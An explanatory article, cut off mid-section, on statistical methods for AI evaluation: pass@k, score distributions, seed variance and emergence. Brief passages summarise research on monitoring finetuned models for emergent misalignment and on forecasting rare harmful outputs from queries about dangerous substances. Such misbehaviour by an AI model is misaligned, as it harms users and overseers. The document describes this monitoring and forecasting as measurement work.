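# Adaptive AI evaluation using score distributions and correlations between metrics

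## What a headline score leaves out

Researchers measure AI models mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks whose answers a program or another model can grade. The public usually sees one number per model and benchmark, the headline score, which is the average share of tasks the model solved. Developers publish this score in launch announcements, leaderboards rank models by it, and it informs decisions about deployment and policy.

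A headline score summarizes many individual results, and patterns in those results can change while the mean stays the same. Adaptive evaluation uses patterns in the results so far to decide what to measure next, for example by giving a model more attempts at tasks it has just begun to solve. This helps only if some statistic changes before the headline score does, and changes because the model's abilities have changed. An evaluator therefore needs to know which statistics meet that condition and whether they can be trusted.

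### The table behind the score

The raw output of an evaluation is a table with one row per result. Each row identifies the model, the item (a single question or task), the attempt, the metric and the date, and gives the result, often just 1 for success or 0 for failure. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of this table as a grid of subjects by items, the same grid that psychometricians, who study mental testing, use to record students' exam answers. If ability changes over time, the grid also needs to record when each answer was given.

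The attempt column matters because a language model samples its answers, so the same model can pass an item once and fail it the next time. The metric column matters because the same output can score differently under different metrics. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use. On the same runs, Astra scored 90.8% with partial credit and 87.2% when only complete solutions counted.

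A headline score is one model's result on one metric, averaged over items and attempts. Few evaluators publish the individual results behind the average. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, describes item-level evidence as "routinely discarded once aggregate scores are computed". The paper presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models, to show that this evidence could be preserved.

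Headline scores often leave out the settings of a run as well. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an older Meta model with published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The evaluators had used different harnesses, meaning the software, prompts, tools and budget for running a model on a benchmark. Batzner and colleagues gathered more than 200,000 results in a common format they designed. When they weighted the 31 original reporting formats equally, only 23% of records included the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. An analyst who finds a jump in scores in records like these often cannot check whether the settings also changed.

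### Two models that both score 40%

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. Model A solves each task with probability 0.4. Model B always solves the same 40 tasks and never solves the other 60.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected headline score | 40% | 40% |
| Tasks solved at least once in ten tries | 99.4% | 40% |
| Tasks solved in all ten tries | 0.01% | 40% |
| Standard deviation of the score from one run to the next | 4.9 points | 0 |

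The 99.4% is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, the chance that at least one of ten independent tries succeeds. Evaluators call this measure pass@k, where k is the number of tries. A user who can easily check answers and retry would much prefer A, but A is close to useless for a user who needs it to work every time.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, use almost the same pair of models to show what the mean leaves out. For each threshold τ between 0 and 1, they plot the share of tasks that a model solves with probability at least τ. Model A's curve stays at 100% up to τ = 0.4 and then drops to zero, while Model B's is 40% for every τ above zero. The area under each curve is 0.4. They prove that this area always equals the expected headline score, so models with differently shaped curves get the same score whenever the areas match.

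One run with a single attempt per item cannot reveal the shape either. The reason is a standard identity that Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies to language models. Write p for a model's success probability on an item. Then:

total variance of results = variance of p across items + average of p(1 − p) over items

The two terms are 0 and 0.24 for model A, and 0.24 and 0 for model B. Running the benchmark once gives only their total, which is 0.24 for both models. The evaluator has to run items more than once to separate the terms using only the scores.

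Real models fall at different points between A and B. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra five times on the 50 OSWorld tasks. It completed 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times and six tasks never, which is nearly what model B would do. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports more mixed results for DeepSWE-preview, an open model tuned for coding, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. It solved 34.4% of issues on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% all five times. With the same mean, model A would have solved about 88% at least once and 0.5% all five times, while model B would have solved the same 34.4% on every attempt.

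The difference matters for early detection. Suppose a successor to model B gains a 2% chance of solving each of the 60 tasks that B never solves. Its expected headline score rises from 40% to 41.2%. That rise would be hard to notice, because the gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across the configurations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested. But with ten tries at each of the 60 tasks, the successor would solve about 11 of them at least once, while B would solve none. Part of this advantage comes from collecting more data, since ten tries also make the mean score more precise. A fair comparison between a new signal and the headline score has to use the same number of attempts for both.

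### Four distributions under one name

If a chart of results has two humps, one near zero and one near the top of the scale, their meaning depends on what the chart counts.

A model's average score can hide the fact that it has mastered some tasks and not others. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) gives the example of a model with 90% accuracy in microbiology and 50% in plant biology, whose average describes neither. It also reports that biology questions dominate ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, so a model that specializes in biology can outrank one with more even abilities. A sudden gain can also be uneven. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a forum post by Lizka (2026), considers a 20-point jump on FrontierMath, a benchmark of 300 hard mathematics problems. The 60 newly solved problems might reflect a broad advance, or they might all have depended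 on one skill the model had lacked.

If the chart shows scores from repeated attempts at a single task, two humps mean that the model sometimes nearly finishes the task and sometimes hardly gets anywhere. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in web applications, includes an expense-reimbursement task on which a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. The paper explains that an early choice puts the attempt on a good or bad path, and later steps widen the gap. Even at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness, Bjarnason and colleagues found run-to-run standard deviations above 1.5 points.

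Scores also vary between training runs. Two runs with the same data and design but different random seeds produce different models, and one may acquire an ability that the other still lacks. In a distribution of scores across runs, two peaks would mean that some runs had acquired the ability and others had not. Asking one finished model the same question a thousand times doesn't measure this variation, because the model's weights don't change. Outsiders usually see only one of these models, the one the developer released.

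The remaining chart shows the distribution of different models' scores on one benchmark, and its shape depends heavily on which models are included. Two humps may show only that the sample contained large and small models. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* compares 66 models from before November 2023 on MMLU with 72 models from after June 2024 on MMLU-Pro, a version designed to be harder. The newer models still score markedly higher. Better models, leaked test answers, or a benchmark that had become too easy would each produce that shift, and the overall scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

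### Signals between benchmarks

So far every signal has come from within one benchmark. Two more need a battery, a set of benchmarks analysed together.

A headline score doesn't show how scores on different benchmarks correlate. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and a single dimension, the general factor, accounts for most of the differences between models. If new models began to improve on some benchmarks but not the rest, the correlations would weaken, possibly before any average looked unusual. But correlations are calculated across a group of models, so a single release barely changes them. Estimating them also requires a reasonably full table of results. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) assembled public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and could fill only 23.3% of the cells.

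The other signal is the pace of improvement. Analysts combine many benchmarks into one index and compare how fast it rises before and after some date. The ratio of the two rates is called the slope ratio. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows how to fit a common scale to each model's average scores, which it uses because many benchmarks lack item-level data. The paper acknowledges that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty doubles its weight in the fit, even though no model's answers have changed.

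Lizka doubts that combining benchmarks makes such trends reliable. Benchmarks resemble one another, so 20 that show the same acceleration may be equivalent to about three independent observations. Most benchmark scores also have no natural unit. If a benchmark has many tasks of similar difficulty, progress looks fast while models pass through that range. This second problem affects any interpretation of a score's slope, and averaging many benchmarks into an index doesn't remove it unless their distortions happen to cancel.

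### Early warning and false alarms

These statistics are all meta-signals: statistics computed from many scores, such as the shape of their distribution or their correlations, that an evaluator watches for change. A capability change is a change in what a model, or a line of successive models, can do, so that its success probabilities differ on the same items, with the same harness and metric. The 14.9-point difference between the two LLaMA scores was not a capability change, because both scores came from the same model.

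Showing that a signal moved because capability changed takes more evidence than showing that it moved, and showing that it moved before the headline score also takes evidence about timing. Lead time is the time when the headline score shows a change minus the time when the meta-signal shows it, so a positive value means an early alarm. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses the same subtraction for a different event. The paper follows models during additional training that can make them misbehave well beyond the subject of the training data, and compares when the observed rate of such behaviour first passes 6% with when a monitor predicts it. In the runs where both events occurred, 4 alarms came early, 16 came at the crossing and 4 came late. The monitor tracked the change well but gave almost no warning, with a mean lead of 0.4 training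 steps.

A detector can score very well on the usual measure and still raise its alarm late. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tests whether probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, can warn that the model is about to fall into a loop. For Apertus and Llama models, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens (word fragments) before the loop began. For a Mistral model, the probes detected 99% of loops, but the median first alarm came after the loop had begun.

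The false alarm rate is how often a method signals a change when none has happened. Measuring it requires cases in which nothing changes, and a history of successful models contains few of those. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports on 18 training runs designed so that the ability in question could never emerge, some by withholding the necessary data and some by altering the architecture. None of the 18 produced a false alarm. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the true false alarm rate were 15%, 18 independent runs would all be free of false alarms about one time in twenty.

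The way errors are counted can also mislead. The trait-space study counted five false positives among its checkpoints, but in each case the run later passed the 6% line. Those alarms would count as early warnings rather than errors if whole runs were judged instead of single checkpoints.

"Early" also needs a unit, which could be training steps, model size or calendar time. A warning some training steps ahead helps the developer, who has the intermediate checkpoints, and the speed of the run determines how many hours of notice it gives. A pattern that appears in small models before large ones is early in model size, but it gives the public no extra time if both models are released on the same day. A combined index can give a lead in calendar time, but it can't measure that lead more finely than the gaps between releases.

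After an alarm, an evaluator can borrow from computerised adaptive testing, which is used in exams such as the GRE and picks each question based on the current estimate of ability. Truong and colleagues show that it reaches 95% reliability on AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark of 4,985 items, with about 31 items. That method is designed to measure a fixed ability with few items. An evaluator responding to an alarm expects the ability to be changing, and may add attempts, write new items or bring in another benchmark, any of which can change the score on its own. For example, if the evaluator responds to the first stray successes of Model B's successor by testing only the 60 tasks on which they appeared, the raw success rate falls from 40% to 2% even though the model has improved.

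## Success rates across tasks and repeated attempts

Ten attempts at each unsolved task were enough to distinguish Model B from its slightly better successor. Repeated attempts let an evaluator estimate a model's success probability on every task and look for changes on tasks it almost never solves.

### Estimating rare successes

If a model solves an item c times in n independent attempts, the natural estimate of its success probability is c/n. The smallest nonzero estimate is 1/n, so the number of attempts sets the resolution. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) shows three programming problems that Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Ten attempts at each would usually be enough to tell the first two apart, but Codex would fail all ten on the third about 95% of the time.

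The same paper gives the standard estimator for pass@k. It uses the probability that k attempts, picked at random from the n on record, are all failures:

pass@k = average over items of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem and reported k up to 100. If one of a problem's 200 samples succeeded, a random 100 of them would include it half the time, so the estimate of pass@100 is 50%. Putting the observed rate of 0.005 into 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ gives only 39%. This shortcut is biased and underestimates the true value on average. The unbiased estimator needs at least k recorded attempts per item, so 200 samples are too few to estimate pass@1000 directly.

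The sampling temperature also affects pass@k. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 was best for a hundred. Higher temperatures make the attempts more varied, which helps when only one of them has to work. If an evaluator tests two models at different temperatures, one can therefore get a higher pass@100 even if both are equally capable.

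### A tenfold gain that one run would miss

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. A model solves each of 20 tasks with probability 0.001 and has no chance on the other 80. Its successor solves each of the same 20 with probability 0.01.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Expected headline score | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| Chance that a single run contains any success | 2% | 18% |
| pass@100 | 1.9% | 12.7% |
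| Expected successes in 100 attempts at every task | 2 | 20 |

The 12.7% is 20% × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A leaderboard based on one attempt per task would most likely show 0% for both models, even though one is ten times as likely as the other to solve each of the 20 tasks.

As with Model B's successor, most of the benefit comes from the extra attempts, since the mean over the same 10,000 attempts also rises tenfold. Pass@100 adds information about how the successes are spread across tasks. If the successor had instead gained a 20% chance on one task and none on the rest, its headline score would also be 0.2%, but its pass@100 would be only 1%. Weak ability across 20 tasks leaves more room for growth than fair ability on one.

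### Scoring rules and the dispute over emergence

All-or-nothing scoring can hide progress even when the evaluator runs many attempts. If an answer needs ten correct tokens and the model gets each one right independently, per-token accuracies of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give exact-match scores of about 3%, 11%, 35% and 60%. The step from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 8 points, while the step from 0.9 to 0.95, half as large, adds 25. Someone who saw only the exact-match scores would think the model had suddenly begun to learn.

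In 2022, Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that are absent in small models and appear suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness came mainly from the choice of metric. They noted that a model's average error in predicting the next token falls smoothly as models grow. If the probability of a correct token rises smoothly too, the probability of L correct tokens in a row is roughly that probability to the power L, which stays near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs steeply. Edit distance, which counts the wrong tokens in an answer, changes gradually over the same range.

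"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability between smaller and larger models result from the choice of metric. It used the GPT-3 family and two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Accuracy jumped with model size when answers had four or five digits, but the jump disappeared when the same outputs were scored by edit distance. With more test questions, even the smallest models had above-chance accuracy, which the original tests had been too small to show. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the abilities that annotators had labelled emergent appeared under two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives full credit when the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise.

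*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the mechanism more generally. A benchmark often reports whether an underlying score has passed a threshold, so a steady rise in that score appears as a sudden change from failure to success. Across a whole benchmark, the headline score rises gradually if the items' thresholds are spread out, but jumps if most of them are close together.

The replies disputed different parts of the argument. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested whether continuous metrics remove the jumps. Throughout training, it scored models on MMLU and C-Eval, a benchmark of Chinese exam questions, using accuracy, the probability assigned to the correct option, and the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities. All three began to improve sharply once the training loss fell below a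 certain value. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes on several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, though none of these is a success rate on a task. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found that results from different training runs can form two separate groups even under a continuous loss.

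Another objection, raised by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, is that a smooth substitute metric doesn't explain the sudden rise in the metric that people care about. A user who needs a correct ten-token answer gains little when per-token accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.6. According to the review *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Lu and colleagues attribute many supposedly emergent abilities to memory, linguistic knowledge and learning from the examples in the prompt. Their explanation could be right whether or not the curve has a jump, because it concerns what the abilities consist of.

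*Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness of these jumps as contested. The evidence indicates that many published jumps came from thresholds and small test sets, but that some remain after both have been removed. The first group matters more for early detection, because a finer measure would have shown those abilities developing. An evaluator can record partial credit or token probabilities next to the all-or-nothing score, as long as the finer measure tracks the same task. But per-token accuracy can also rise because the model has learned the format of an answer, even if it still gets the content wrong.

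### Forecasts from the low end

Hu and colleagues kept the pass-or-fail metric and increased the number of attempts. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to an item until r of them pass, then estimates the success probability as r/K, where K is the number of samples drawn. They set r to 1 or 2 and stopped at about 100,000 samples, so easy items need very few samples and most of the sampling goes to hard ones.

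The maximum-likelihood estimate r/K is biased upward when an evaluator stops at the first success. With r = 1 and a true rate of 1%, the estimate averages about 4.7%, because an early lucky success produces a very high value. At a true rate of 0.1%, it averages about 0.7%, so a real tenfold improvement looks like a sevenfold one. With r of at least 2, an evaluator can use the unbiased estimate (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead.

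To test whether these tiny rates could predict later performance, Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. From the assumption that token-level loss follows a power law, they derived a formula for the success rate of a model with N parameters:

success rate ≈ exp(−c·N^(−α))

If the formula holds, log(−log(success rate)) plotted against log N is a straight line. They fitted the formula to the models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, using the loss on correct answers to help with the hardest items, and then predicted the success rate of the 2.4-billion-parameter model.

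| Task | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first model series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

HumanEval is the set of 164 programming problems that Chen and colleagues released with Codex, and the other two tasks come from BIG-Bench. The 0.05% error given in the abstract is the lowest of the four. Even the 19% error is small for a success rate of about one in 400, where conventional tests show almost nothing.

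The formula failed in a more worrying way on eight other tasks, which required models to pick up unusual patterns from examples. On five of them, success rose faster with model size than any straight line could fit, so a forecast from the small models would have been too low. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 samples, so those points are missing. Hu and colleagues call the faster pattern "accelerated emergence". They prove that a chain of reasoning steps can't explain it if each step follows the formula, because the hardest step eventually limits the whole chain. They suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that one that improves faster takes over as the model grows. A curve based on this idea fitted the data better, but they describe their test of the explanation as superficial.

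Averages over items of mixed difficulty can also hide a trend. On some benchmarks, as models grow, accuracy on hard questions falls and then rises, while accuracy on easy questions rises, dips and then improves steadily. These changes cancel out, so the average stays flat until accuracy on the easy questions starts rising again. Fitting the two groups separately can help predict when the average will rise. The evaluator needs to sort the questions by difficulty using separate data. Suppose Model A solves any question with probability 0.4, and the evaluator labels every question it fails in one run as "hard". In the next run, A's accuracy on those questions would jump from 0% to about 40% even though the model hadn't changed. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a related approach that avoids this problem by using simpler proxy tasks whose results correlate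 with later success on the harder ones.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predicted how bad a fixed model's worst response would be as people sent it more queries. For each query, they measured the probability that the model produces a given harmful output. They then extrapolated the highest of these probabilities using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes.

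The method transforms each probability p into −log(−log p) and fits a straight line between this value and the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it, using only the ten highest values. Under this fit, −log p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻³ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻², then −log₁₀ p has shrunk from 3 to 2, a factor of two thirds. The forecast is then 1.33 for the worst of 10,000 queries, which is a probability of 4.6%, and 0.89 for the worst of 100,000, which is 13%.

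Jones and colleagues tested this by generating 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. Across all evaluation sizes, the figure was 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries rather than just the highest. Most of these tests used the model's token probabilities for one specific harmful answer. In a smaller test with repeated sampling from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method was right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

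This lets an evaluator forecast risk for a larger number of queries, but not for future models. A rising forecast from one model version to the next could still be useful, but each forecast depends on only ten values, so a few unusual queries can change it. The method also assumes that later queries resemble the tested ones, and attackers have a strong incentive to use different ones. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates each query's risk more efficiently and uses the results to forecast the risk on queries not yet seen. For example, if one query in 100,000 exceeds a danger threshold, a deployment with 10,000 independent queries has about a 10% chance of containing at least one such query.

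The curve of pass@k against k also reflects how success probabilities are distributed near zero. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. But the average share of a benchmark left unsolved often falls only as a power of k. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) attribute this slower decline to the number of problems with very low success probabilities. They prove that for large k the unsolved share falls as k^(−b) if the density of success probabilities near zero behaves like p^(b−1), and that the converse holds under mild conditions. When success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1, and doubling the number of attempts halves the unsolved share. When b is 0.5, more problems have success probabilities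 near zero, and halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts.

They checked the pattern on 128 mathematics problems with Pythia, a family of open research models. They also turned it into a forecasting method, in which an evaluator fits a distribution to the success rates of individual problems and calculates the pass@k curve from that, instead of fitting a line to the curve itself. In synthetic data with a known exponent b, this reduced the relative error by roughly a factor of ten. The method can't measure rates below one over the number of samples. It only counts how many problems fall in that range, and the assumed shape of the distribution fills in the rest. It can't distinguish a problem that the model can never solve from one that it would solve once in a million attempts, even though only the unsolvable problem puts a ceiling on pass@k.

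All the accuracy figures above for forecasts tested on real models come from systems well behind today's frontier. Hu and colleagues used models with at most 2.4 billion parameters, and Jones and colleagues used the Claude 3 and 3.5 generation. The mathematics doesn't depend on a model's age, but the errors might be larger or smaller for newer models.

### Comparing two distributions

The simplest way to compare an old and a new model's success rates on the same tasks is to count flips, which are tasks that only the new model solved (gains) or only the old model solved (losses). Suppose each model gets one attempt per task, both solve 40 of 100, and there are 12 gains and 12 losses. The mean success rate is unchanged. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no results, also shows no difference because it compares the number of gains with the number of losses.

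Whether 24 flips indicate a change depends on how many would occur between two runs of the old model. Model A, with a 0.4 chance of success on every task, would on average show 24 gains and 24 losses, so 12 of each would be fewer than expected by chance. Model B would show no flips between its own runs, so the same 24 flips would prove that something had changed. The evaluator needs repeated runs of the old model to know which case applies.

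When each item has many attempts, two common measures give the distance between distributions of success rates. Both use cumulative curves, which show the share of items at or below each success rate. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. The Wasserstein distance, in its simplest form, is the area between them, which equals the average amount by which success rates have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Zhao and colleagues used a version of the Wasserstein distance to compare scores across training runs at different model sizes.

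Both distances ignore which item is which. Suppose the old model solves 50 tasks with probability 0.8 and another 50 with probability 0.2, for a mean of 50%. Two possible successors have the same mean:

| Successor | Mean | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Wasserstein | Average absolute change per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every task with probability 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Solves the first 50 with probability 0.2 and the others with 0.8 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

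The second successor has lost most of its ability on half the benchmark and gained as much on the other half. The paired comparison shows this change, but the mean and both distances do not.

The distances are also insensitive at the low end, where early signs of a new ability would appear. In the earlier example, with 20 tasks rising from 0.001 to 0.01, the Wasserstein distance is 0.0018. With 100 attempts per task, the largest gap between the observed curves is about 0.11, but for two sets of 100 items, a gap must reach about 0.19 to be significant at the 5% level in the standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Counting flips works better here. The new model would solve about 11 or 12 tasks that the old model never solved in 100 attempts, and the old model would solve at most about one that the new model never solved. If neither model were better, a split as uneven as 11 to 1 would occur less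 than 1% of the time.

A shuffling test works with any of these measures. For each task, the evaluator pools both models' attempts, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the distance. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large the distance gets when no task's success probability has changed. The average absolute change per task needs this test most, because noise alone always makes it positive. The test requires more than one attempt per model on each task, since shuffling single attempts can turn a gain into a loss but can't change the number of flips.

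Repeated attempts at one task are not independent evidence about a benchmark's subject. Suppose an evaluator runs Model B 100 times on each of 100 tasks and treats the 10,000 results as independent, which gives a standard error of 0.5 points. But B always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on others, so a new sample of 100 tasks from the same subject could easily give 35% or 45%. Grouping the results by task gives the right standard error for B's success rate on the subject, 4.9 points. To compare two models, the evaluator takes the difference in success rate on each task and calculates the standard error from the spread of those differences.

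Items can also resemble one another. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that removing overly similar questions changed accuracy by statistically significant amounts on benchmarks where models had uneven abilities, while accuracy stayed stable on benchmarks where performance was more even. If ten of the newly solved tasks are variants of one problem, an evaluator should count them as one group, or the gain will look much broader than it is.

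### Zeros, guesses and successes nobody can find

A task with no successes may still have a success probability above zero. If a model fails n independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success probability is about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)^n is about 0.05. After 100 failures the limit is 3%, so the model could still have the 1% rate of the improved model in the example. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures on each task, or 300,000 attempts for a benchmark of 100 tasks. Pooling results across tasks takes fewer attempts but only limits the average rate. If 10,000 attempts spread over 100 tasks all fail, the limit on the average is 0.03%, but one of those tasks could still have a rate of 1% or more.

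A model can occasionally succeed by guessing, without any ability. Picking at random among four options gives a pass@10 of 94%, so Hu and colleagues restricted PassUntil to tasks on which guessing almost never works. They still had to remove some items from Emoji Movie, where the model names a film from a row of emoji, because a few film titles are common words such as "it". Grading errors can also produce false successes. If a grader wrongly accepts one bad answer in 1,000, a model with no ability reaches a pass@100 of 9.5%. Leaked answers can also let a model succeed on tasks it would otherwise always fail. An evaluator should read the first successes on a task before treating them as an early sign of ability, which is feasible because there are so few.

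A correct answer may also be of little use if nobody can identify it. Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on standalone functions. It solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one sample, and for 77.5% at least one of 100 samples passed the tests (pass@100). When they instead chose the sample with the highest average token probability under the model, without running the tests, it solved 44.5%, which kept only about a sixth of the gain. Pass@100 therefore greatly overstates what the model can do for a user who can't check its answers. With an automatic check, such as a test suite or a proof checker, even a 1% success rate is usable, though each solution takes 100 attempts on average.

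## Differences between training runs before a capability appears

Repeated attempts test only the model that a developer trained, and another training run with a different random seed could produce a model with different abilities. The seed determines the model's initial weights and usually the order of its training data.

These small differences matter most when the training data allow more than one solution. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions. Every question they trained on fits both the correct English rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and a simpler rule that moves whichever auxiliary comes first. Only the test sentences distinguish the two. With one mix of training data, most of the 80 six-layer models scored 100% on the test, while some had learned the simpler rule and scored 0%. The three-layer models' scores clustered around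 70%.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside the models. They used ten training runs of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. On a task that required continuing a repeated sequence, all ten runs succeeded at the two largest sizes, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between two checkpoints (saved copies of the model). The jump came when several attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to use, learned the pattern the task needs. Copying the patterns of 16 heads into the checkpoint before the jump recovered most of the ability.

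### Smooth odds that look like a jump

Suppose a successful run scores 90% on some task, a failed run scores 0%, and the chance of success rises steadily with model size:

| Model size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a run succeeds | 5% | 20% | 40% | 70% | 95% |
| Mean score over many runs | 4.5% | 18% | 36% | 63% | 85.5% |
| Most common score (the mode) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 90% |

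A developer who trains one model of each size would see only scores of 0 or 90. The first success would most often come at size 3 or 4, but about a quarter of the time it would come at size 1 or 2. In about 30% of such series, a larger model would fail after a smaller one had succeeded.

This gives a third explanation for the sudden jumps that Wei and Schaeffer disagreed about. The jump in a single series is real, because each model either has the ability or lacks it, but the model size at which it appears depends partly on chance.

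### Counting and addition with hundreds of seeds

Zhao and colleagues measured these odds by training models on a counting task and an addition task, with 250 seeds at each model size for counting and 200 for addition. In the counting task, a model receives two numbers and writes out every number from the first to the second. It trains on sequences of up to 30 numbers and is tested on sequences of 60. In the addition task, it trains on examples with up to 35 digits and is tested on examples with 40. The models varied in depth (number of layers) and width (number of attention heads per layer).

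On addition, the most common score rose sharply at a certain depth or width, while the mean rose more smoothly. The share of runs that scored above 20% and the average score of those runs also rose gradually, with one exception between two and three layers. Scores split into two groups when models reached three layers, or two heads per layer. Most runs still failed at that size, so the split appeared in smaller models than the jump in the most common score did.

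On the counting task, an evaluator who used the same seed number for every model size would have seen a sudden jump with seed 93 but a nearly straight line with seed 205. The choice of number has no consistent effect across sizes, since the same seed gives unrelated initial weights in models of different sizes.

The counting task also shows how a mean can mislead. As four-layer models became wider, their mean accuracy fell before it recovered. It fell because fewer runs scored above 50%, although the runs that did kept improving throughout. Someone who saw only the mean could mistake this drop in the number of successful runs for a drop in how accurately those runs counted.

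### Two statistics to watch

Hartigan's dip test checks whether a set of results has more than one peak:

1. Sort the runs by score and draw the cumulative curve, which gives the share of runs at or below each score.
2. Among all distributions with a single peak, find the one whose cumulative curve stays closest to the observed one. A single-peaked curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it.
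3. Take the largest vertical gap between the two curves. This is the dip.
4. Draw many random samples of the same size from a flat distribution and calculate the dip of each. The p-value is the share of these dips that are at least as large as the observed one.

If the runs form two tight groups, the dip is half the smaller group's share of the runs, so it can't exceed 0.25. With 80 runs, a flat distribution gives a dip above roughly 0.05 about one time in twenty, so the smaller group needs about nine runs for the test to detect two peaks at the 5% level. If only four of the 80 runs succeed, the dip is 0.025 and the test doesn't detect two peaks, even though an early warning should catch those four successes.

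The other statistic is a version of the Wasserstein distance, which compares the runs at each size with the runs at the largest size. The evaluator sorts both sets of scores, pairs them in order from lowest to highest, and takes the square root of the average squared difference. Suppose that at the largest size 90% of runs score 1 and the rest score 0. The distance is then 0.95 at a size where every run scores 0, 0.92 where 5% score 1, and 0.63 where half score 1. In the addition experiment, the distance fell sharply when the two groups appeared and then changed gradually over the sizes where the most common score jumped.

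This distance can't provide a live warning because developers usually train the largest models last. An evaluator could instead measure the distance from the smallest models. If all of those fail, the distance equals the square root of the share of runs that succeed, so a 5% success rate already gives 0.22. But a single lucky run among 200 gives 0.07, and in this simple case counting the successful runs provides the same information.

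### The test on Qwen2.5

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, and replaced the weights in its final attention layer and output layer with random ones. Then they trained the whole model further on mixes of news text and MMLU questions, repeating the process 80 times for each mix.

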